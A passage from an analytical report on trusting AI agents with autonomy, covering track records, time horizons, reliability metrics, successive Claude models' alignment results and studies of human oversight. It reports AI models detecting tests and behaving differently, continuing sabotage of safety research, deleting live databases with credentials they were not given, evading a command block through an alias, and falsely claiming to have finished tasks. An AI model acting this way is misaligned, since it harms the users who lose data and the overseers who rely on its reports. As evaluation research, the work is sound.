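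The discount seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to extend authority based on a track record. The old record loses most of its value when the new model is much more capable, which is also when people most want to give it more to do. Two months later, Anthropic again relied on experience with earlier models when it assessed Claude Mythos 5, partly because that model seemed so similar to Mythos Preview. Other new models differ more from earlier ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked.

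New models also come out faster than evidence about them accumulates. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time the software company's agent makes about 2,200 changes, which can show at best that the disaster rate is below 1 in 730. If the company restarts its count with each new model, it will never reach 30,000 changes. It could count each old change as a tenth of a new one, but no statistical rule can determine whether a tenth is the right weight.

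The work also changes, even when the model stays the same. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. An agent given nine of the first kind of task for each of the second would succeed about 74% of the time. If its managers were pleased with that record and began giving it equal numbers of both, its success rate would fall to 52%, even though it had become no worse at either kind of task.

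Failures can also come in batches, because every copy of an agent runs the same model. Suppose that disasters still average 1 in 10,000 changes but arrive 100 at a time, when some unusual condition sets off the same fault in every copy. There will then be an average of one batch per million changes. If failures were independent, the agent would get through 30,000 changes without a disaster only 5% of the time. With batches it does so 97% of the time, so a clean run of that length is almost worthless as evidence. Running more copies at once doesn't help if they all work under the same conditions, since even a thousand copies doing a month of routine work won't show what happens when the company moves its database.

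### Behaving differently under test

An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem that doesn't arise with brakes or aircraft computers.

In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, a hospital's system was about to automatically fill a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test", worked out what it was probably meant to measure, and decided to alert someone without intervening itself. That may well be the right thing to do, but the result partly reflects what the model thinks evaluators want, which makes it weaker evidence of how the model handles a dangerous prescription.

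Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one underlying model, gives unusually detailed measurements of this awareness. The researchers measured it in three ways:

- They looked in the model's internal activity for patterns associated with being tested or watched.
- They used a tool that translates internal activity into text, and counted how often the text concerned being tested.
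- They asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been artificial.

All three methods found a lot of awareness of being tested in the company's main set of behavioural tests. This awareness was lowest in tests built from Anthropic staff's real coding sessions, but two of the methods still found clearly more of it there than in the staff's actual work.

To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with it and reran the tests. Several kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly. In a separate experiment on coding tasks from training, they suppressed the model's representation of being graded. The model then claimed less often to have followed the user's instructions, and presented fewer minor decisions as judgement calls. These changes are stylistic, but they show the model adjusting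 its work for a grader.

The modest size of the effect is somewhat reassuring. But the three measures agreed only weakly, so Anthropic can't be sure that it suppressed all of the model's awareness of being tested, and the true effect could be larger. The company is still fairly confident that it would notice a major problem, because earlier models behaved in real use much as the tests had predicted. It also suggests that a real emergency might look so strange that the model would suspect a test there too, which would make suspicious-looking tests representative, but it doesn't have enough records of real emergencies to check this.

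More testing can't solve this problem if the model recognises the tests. If it misbehaves ten times as often when it thinks nobody is checking, 30,000 clean tests are still consistent with misbehaviour in 1 in 1,000 real tasks. The company needs either tests that the model can't distinguish from real work or evidence from the work itself.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do alone is METR's time horizon, and people often read it as a measure of how long an agent can safely work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is neither a limit on working time nor a measure of safety. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

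chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about every four. Cotra, who works at METR, puts it at about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, the longest horizon METR trusted that set of tasks to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do, although the model sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR's latest update,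 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that such progress is becoming harder to measure.

The trend is more certain than any single figure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but hardly affected how fast they double. This uncertainty matters more to a company deciding what its agent may do today, which needs the current horizon, than to forecasters, who mostly need the trend.

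No employer would give unrestricted access to a live system to someone who succeeds only half the time. Autonomy requires a much higher success rate, and the chance of failure grows with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n steps right with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need 99.99% per step. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) suggests that agents behave roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The chance of success is then 2<sup>−t/h</sup>, where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

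The table gives the results of both formulas for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The results for METR's curve use an assumed 80% horizon a fifth as long, about the ratio in METR's original results.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant chance of failure | Longest task, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 31 minutes |
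| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.99% | 8 seconds | 1 second |

The lower rows are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. Both formulas are also too simple, because agents often notice and repair their own mistakes, and a misread instruction can spoil every later step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steeply. Failures are also spread unevenly among tasks of similar length. With GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of a little over two hours, METR's agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. If the company could tell these groups apart in advance, it could safely hand over far more than the table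 suggests.

Real work is harder than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured the company's agents on its own research work, and Udinmwen reports that they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The commentator Naam (2026) gives figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* which imply that the agents could reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes. He estimates that METR's method would give a length 33 times as great for the same models. That estimate extrapolates from other benchmarks, and some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so the true gap could be much smaller.

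The weakest results are on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models have also improved at this kind of work over the past year, from clearly below the staff's standard to about level with it.

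Even a perfect measurement of the horizon wouldn't show what happens when the agent fails, which matters most in deciding how much authority to give it. Most failed coding tasks produce broken code that an engineer throws away. It may be safe to leave a model with a two-hour horizon alone with documentation, but even a 100-hour horizon doesn't rule out a model deleting a database in its first minute.

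### Decisions that a record can settle

How long a record has to be depends on how much a failure costs. The next table keeps the software company's figures and changes only the cost of a disaster.

| Cost of one disaster | Highest acceptable rate | Clean changes needed | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 weeks |
| $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 weeks |
| $500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | nearly 3 years |
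| $50 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | nearly 290 years |

If a new model arrives every 11 weeks, the company can settle only the first of these cases from the track record alone. It could settle the second if the old model's record still counts as some evidence about the new one, but the others require different evidence. Often the company will do better to change the case than to wait for more data. For example, backups that reduce the cost of a lost database from $500,000 to $5,000 would shorten the wait from three years to less than two weeks.

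The outcome also has to become known quickly. A broken button produces complaints within the hour, but an attacker may take 18 months to find a security flaw, and until then the change that introduced it counts as a success. By that time the company may have replaced the model several times. And the decision has to come up often. An agent that approves small refunds builds up thousands of results in a month, while an agent that advises on which company to buy may have two results in a decade, both open to argument.

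A good track record strongly supports letting an agent release routine fixes that engineers can reverse, provided that someone keeps counting failures after the engineers stop reviewing the fixes. It gives little support for letting the agent change its own permissions, because a company would make that decision only a few times, might not be able to undo it, and could lose the ability to detect that it had gone wrong.

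## Whether reliability and alignment improve as capability does

The software company can get a capability score within hours of its supplier releasing a new model, long before the model has a track record. If reliability and alignment usually rise with that score, testing them separately would add expense but little information. Otherwise, the company may give the new agent more authority because of its score while knowing almost nothing about how it fails.

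### Fifteen models, twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to find out whether reliability improves with capability. They presented the final version of their study in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent must answer by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to simulated customers and changing their bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contain errors such as wrong answer keys.

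Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agent's tools fail a fifth of the time and rearranged the format of its data. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another AI model checked the record for broken rules. The results went into twelve metrics:

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
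| | Mix of actions | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of steps each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change |
| | Rewording | Accuracy when the same request comes in other words |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated 80% certain succeed 80% of the time |
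| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident on tasks it got right |
| | Brier score | Both at once, from the squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the harm is when the agent does break one |

Outcome consistency, the score that separated agents A and B earlier, is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.64 at p = 0.9, and 1 at p = 1. One failure in ten therefore lowers the score by more than a third, which seems right for a company that wants to stop checking the agent's work. With only five runs per task, though, the score is too high on average. An agent that succeeds half the time will average 0.2 instead of 0, because its five results will lean toward success or failure by chance, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the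 time will average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity. An agent that behaves well on 99 tasks in 100 and causes the worst possible harm on the last one scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other groups, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85. They prefer to treat any drop in safety as a reason not to deploy the agent, whatever its other scores.

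### Which parts of reliability follow accuracy

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results online, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from run to run.

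The tracker's main table also supports a milder reading. Accuracy in it runs from 17% to 80%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, which looks like a small range partly because even the weakest agent starts high. The more accurate agents are nearly always the more reliable ones. Ranking the 15 agents by accuracy and then by each metric gives these correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

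| Metric | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.90 |
| Compliance | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.57 |
| Discrimination | 0.42 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 |
| Rewording | 0.16 |

With only 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance. So the more accurate agents broke fewer rules, but the harm when they did break one was not clearly milder, and they were not clearly better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for discrimination, hardly better than guessing. The software company needs this ability to improve, because an agent that could flag its doubtful fixes would let engineers review ten changes a week instead of 200.

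The highest correlation partly results from the formula itself. An agent that always reports complete certainty gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it appears more predictable as its accuracy improves, even though its stated confidence never changes. The Brier score makes up a third of overall reliability, so overall reliability also rises with accuracy.

These results have other weaknesses. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of real work, the researchers ran each with only one set of supporting software, and the AI that judged whether agents broke rules makes mistakes. An early version of the consistency formula gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, which made agents look worse than they were. Some agents also found GAIA's answers in a file they could access or on public websites, until the researchers blocked access to them. The models are also getting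 old. In late November 2026 the newest ones in the tracker were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it had no results for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

### Safety tests that measured intelligence

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about safety tests. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 benchmarks, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on various safety benchmarks. Two of the safety benchmarks were standard tests of alignment with human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models. In MT-Bench, an AI model grades answers to 80 questions using criteria that imitate human preferences.

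Alignment scores on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench had correlations with capability of 0.62 and 0.79. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a high alignment score added little information beyond what another capability score would have provided. More capable models probably score higher because people prefer clever answers and vote for them. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains on such benchmarks as progress on safety.

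A high correlation alone can't show whether alignment improves with capability or the test just measures capability under another name. The second explanation is convincing for these two tests. By the same standard, the Princeton average for overall reliability would not count as separate from capability either, but robustness to rewording clearly would. The 2024 models are now outdated, and neither preference test measured what an agent does with access to a company's files. Developers have since begun to test conduct much more directly.

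### Successive Claude models

Anthropic's system cards for 2026 come closest to a series. The company's main test is an automated audit, in which one AI model plays the users and often the tools, trying to draw out bad behaviour, and another scores the result on several dozen measures. For Mythos 5 this took about 2,900 sessions, based on some 1,450 scenarios. Anthropic's overall verdicts on its models, which also draw on other tests, were as follows:

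| Model (2026) | Capability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Highest so far | Best so far |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Highest so far | Slightly behind Mythos Preview, level with Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Below recent Opus and Mythos models | Behind them, but mostly ahead of Sonnet 4.6 |
| Opus 5 (July) | Not above Fable 5 overall | Best so far |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Highest so far | Slightly behind Opus 5, ahead of Mythos 5 |

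Alignment tended to rise with capability. Anthropic found its smaller Sonnet 5 less aligned than the stronger models of the time, and Mythos 5.1 better aligned than Mythos 5. But twice in five months the company's most capable model was not its best aligned, and Opus 5, for which Anthropic reported record alignment, was no more capable overall than Fable 5. This pattern suggests that the two rise together mainly because the company works on both.

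The June card gives figures on how Mythos 5 improved and worsened. The first two rows show results from tests of Anthropic's coding agent. The next two come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused malicious requests | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Helped with legitimate security requests | 95% | 91% | over 99% |
| Partly refused to help with safety research | 15.5% | 14.6% | 7.2% |
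| Carried on sabotaging safety research | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Did not invent a missing file or conversation | 91% | 94% | 82% |

A stronger tendency to carry on with whatever task is in front of it would explain most of these changes in the model. This tendency makes the model more useful to an honest researcher but also less likely to stop when it should. The sabotage figure needs careful interpretation because it measures whether the model continued sabotage after the institute had written the first steps on its behalf. Mythos 5 never started sabotage by itself in the institute's tests, and a model may seldom encounter sabotage already under way in real use.

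Anthropic tested for destructive actions using internal coding sessions in which Claude models had done something like deleting files or altering a live database without adequate permission. It cut each record off just before that action and let the newer models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than the less capable Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also had wider effects, for instance on shared databases instead of local code. Anthropic flagged only 1% to 2% of sessions, even though it had chosen situations where models had already gone wrong.

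Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary internal use found Mythos 5 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. One agent, blocked from using the command "git", defined the letter G to mean "git" and carried on. Anthropic also reports a rate below 0.01% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Without exact rates, these figures don't show whether the behaviour has become more or less common, but they do show that newer models still get round restrictions.

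A single verdict also hides that some behaviors improve while others get worse. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure, and it accepted unverifiable claims of permission more readily than Opus 5. A company might therefore choose Mythos 5.1 to release code but not to answer strangers' emails.

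Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute compared models from several developers using Petri, an open-source audit that Anthropic created. They ran 173 scenarios, with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly all of six measures, ahead of the other developers' models. Anthropic designed the test and reported the result in its own card, so the result may favor Claude. Still, capability alone probably doesn't explain such differences, because the companies' models are close in capability. Reuters also reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests. In contrast to the alignment results, Rabanser and colleagues found that the three companies' models are similarly reliable.

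### Longer tasks and more erratic failures

A more capable model also gets longer and harder tasks, and the kind of failure may change with them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error a model repeats on every run, and variance is the error that changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. On a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, the error is 1 − p, which consists of (1 − p)² from bias and p(1 − p) from variance. Agents A and B each solve 80% of the company's tasks. Agent A always fails the same 20%, so its incoherence is 0. Agent B has an error of 0.2 on every task, of which 0.16 is variance, so its incoherence is 80%.

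Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Question difficulty explains only part of this. When they split the runs of the same question into longer and shorter ones, the longer runs were more incoherent but about as accurate.

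Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, the models improved faster at identifying that point than at moving towards it consistently.

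Incoherence is the share of a model's errors that are erratic, so it can rise while erratic failures become rarer. If a model's error rate falls from 40% to 10% and its incoherence rises from 30% to 60%, erratic failures still drop from 12 in 100 tasks to 6. The models tested are also several generations old. But if the pattern holds, the company should expect a strong agent's failures on long tasks to look like industrial accidents more often than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing.

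Taking the majority answer from several attempts can correct erratic errors if the attempts have no effect until an answer is chosen. If a task has a yes-or-no answer, an agent with an 80% chance of being right on each attempt will be right 94% of the time by a majority of five attempts, while an agent that always fails the same tasks gains nothing. The company can use this method when the agent proposes fixes, but not when its actions take effect at once, because the first attempt could already delete a database.

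### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database of records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the database, but he was able to restore it. Rabanser and colleagues think their tests would have given warning, for example by checking whether the agent still obeyed an order not to delete anything when the order was reworded.

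In April 2026 a much stronger model made a similar mistake at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a password problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took about nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups, although the hosting company later recovered the data.

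Both agents made errors that a careful engineer would not. One ignored an instruction, and the other guessed what a deletion would affect and used a credential nobody had given it for that purpose. (In an audit, Mythos 5 also used a colleague's access token to get round a block, after noting in its reasoning that this was "ethically questionable".) But people's earlier decisions made both agents' errors more damaging. Lemkin's agent could write directly to live data during development, and Replit later began separating development from live data. At PocketOS, the credential was a token someone had created to manage web addresses, but it could delete anything, and the only recent backups were stored on the volume they were supposed to protect.

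Two incidents are too few to estimate failure rates, particularly as far more agents were at work in 2026 than the year before. They do show that improving a model and restricting its access are different remedies. A more reliable agent would have been less likely to make either deletion, but denying the agent the power to delete live data would have prevented both, however poor its judgement.

### Whether training will supply reliability

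Supporters of the performance view can reply that reliability is just another capability. Customers want agents that behave consistently, so developers have good reason to train for it, and an agent that never fails is by definition consistent in its outcomes. The arithmetic partly supports them. If an agent succeeds on a share a of all attempts, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is only 0.36 at 80% success, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but answer that current agents are far from perfect on realistic work and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Companies similarly give better models harder jobs.

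There is also direct evidence that training can improve reliability. Calibration and rule-following have improved noticeably in recent models, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers aimed for this. Discrimination and consistency have improved little, which could mean that they are harder to train or that nobody has yet tried very hard. It is therefore reasonable to expect training to reduce failures that a developer can score automatically. A company deciding now how much autonomy to give an agent still needs to know whether that agent has improved.

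The reply is weaker for alignment, because training rewards what the grader can detect. If deleting a failing test earns the same score as fixing the bug, more training may teach a model to get better at deleting tests. Developers also have to balance alignment against other aims. Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos Preview to compare the alignment findings for Mythos 5 with the company's internal discussions. The instance reported that staff had expected some of the declines as a likely result of improving the model in other ways, and Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable. A developer may be right to accept such a trade-off, but customers who see only the higher capability score won't know about it.

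## Whether human oversight and monitoring make AI systems safer

A company that isn't sure how its agent will behave usually asks a person to check the agent's work. The earlier calculations for the software company were based on the assumption that a reviewing engineer catches 60% of faulty changes. The case for review depends heavily on that figure, because an engineer who catches 5% costs just as much. Researchers have measured how well people catch errors in flight simulators, hospitals and, in 2026, coding tools, and most of the results are discouraging.

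### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission), or follow the machine's advice when other evidence plainly contradicts it (an error of commission).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, put students in a simple flight simulator. Students with only the ordinary gauges responded to 97% of the events that needed a response. Students who also had an automated aid that was usually right responded to only 59% of the events the aid missed.

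Expertise only partly protects human reviewers from following an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

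These results are less outdated than most in this field because they concern people rather than models. A better model may even make the problem worse, since a reviewer who has just seen 200 good suggestions has less reason to check the next one carefully.

Governments have nevertheless relied on human checks. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee official algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that automation bias persists even after training. He also thought the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security, which lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have to defend. If the algorithm then hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. That official may have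 had little chance of catching the error, because overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Green later told the Financial Times (relayed in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

Green would make the institution responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. There is much more evidence for his criticism than for this remedy, but testing oversight takes little effort. The software company, for example, could slip twenty known faults into its engineers' queue and count how many they catch.

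### Combining human and AI judgement

Even a reviewer with some automation bias might improve a good model's results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI system 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI system 73%, and together they reached 90%.

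Those two cases fit the general pattern. Combining people with an AI system tended to improve results when the people were better than the system and to worsen them when the people were worse, probably because weaker performers can't tell when to defer. The clinicians who made a good formula's answers less accurate had the same trouble. If the pattern holds, human involvement will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves.

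This evidence has limits. Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them are now outdated. An engineer who makes ordinary changes slightly worse may still be worth having if she stops one that would delete the customer database, since average accuracy isn't the main reason to have a reviewer. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. An engineer might therefore contribute more by working on a fix with the agent than by approving or rejecting the finished version, though the experiments didn't test coding agents.

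The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors with AI models were more accurate than either doctors or models alone, because the two make different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancel out. The doctors diagnosed each case without seeing the models' answers, so automation bias couldn't arise, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. The software company could copy this by having an engineer work out what a fix should change before opening the agent's version. That would take much longer than just reading the agent's version, so it makes sense only for changes where a mistake would be serious.

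### Approval fatigue

Claude Code used to ask the user before each action by default, until an automated check replaced that default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the requests led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure reported in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the share at 97%.

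A high approval rate doesn't prove much by itself. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of them. What matters is how many dangerous commands people block, and Anthropic tested this. The website Hyrax reports the results:

| | Human testers | Anthropic's automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
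| Early in a session | about 17% | no change over the session |
| After 50 or more requests | about 5% | no change over the session |

Fatigue would explain a fall from 17% to 5%, but the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so it can't be the whole explanation. A command is often a line of code whose effect depends on what else is on the machine, and many people probably couldn't have judged it however alert they were. Hyrax also reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them. They may do so because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans, which appear once per task and are in plain English.

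The automated check did at least as well as manual review on every measure Anthropic tried. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gains if customers let the agent run, since those who adopted the automated check produce about 25% more code changes. Still, a gap between 14% and 89% is too large for ordinary bias to explain. The more serious limitation is that Anthropic could count only the commands it knew were dangerous. The test can't measure how well the check handles dangers nobody at the company has thought of, and the check let 116 commands through even among the known kinds.

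OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, which works in a sandbox, an area of the computer closed off from the rest. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how a separate agent, instead of the user, now decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. OpenAI says that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often in this mode. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests, a higher share than Anthropic's tired users approve. When it refuses one, Codex often finds a safer way to carry on. *Auto-review* lists what the reviewing agent should block, including searches for passwords and access tokens, and destructive actions that might be irreversible. Such a rule targets roughly what went wrong at PocketOS.

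Adding a tired person after an automated check improves safety very little. If the check stops 89% of dangerous commands and a person independently catches 13.6% of the rest, the two together stop 90.5%. People are more useful for reviewing commands that the check flags as uncertain, or for deciding what it should block.

### How people supervise Claude in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed study so far of how much freedom people actually give agents. The researchers used two sources. Records from Claude Code let them follow a whole session from start to finish, but only for one product that people mostly use for programming. Records from the company's public interface, through which thousands of customers build their own agents, are much more varied. There the researchers could see only single tool calls, meaning individual actions such as running a command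 or sending a message. These are the main changes in Claude Code, where a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops or the user stops it:

| Measure | Earlier, or new users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile), October 2025 to January 2026 | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything in advance | about 20% | over 40% |
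| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff, August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

The first row describes one turn in a thousand. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

Anthropic inferred from these figures that there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each new model if capability were the limit. Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff also doubled while the staff were intervening less. Anthropic also contrasts the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's five-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two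 aren't directly comparable because the horizon is measured in human working time.

The smooth growth is good evidence that something other than capability was limiting how much autonomy people gave the model. It could have been caution, but Anthropic also suggests that users were trying more ambitious projects and the product was steadily improving. The overhang also doesn't show that more autonomy would be safe, because "can handle" here means only that the model finishes the work. The PocketOS agent could also finish its work most of the time.

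The second and third rows of the table show that experienced users approve more in advance but also interrupt more. Anthropic attributes this to a different way of supervising. A new user checks each step before it happens and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets Claude work and steps in when something looks wrong. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, runs three or four sessions at once and looks in on them when needed. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review before it goes out.

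The figures fit this explanation but don't prove that the new style is safer. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions mostly steer the work, and only some would prevent harm. The experienced users are also unusual, because the approval figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. The figures for experienced users also leave out people who had a bad experience and gave up.

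Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This is useful if Claude asks at the right moments, but the study couldn't establish whether it does.

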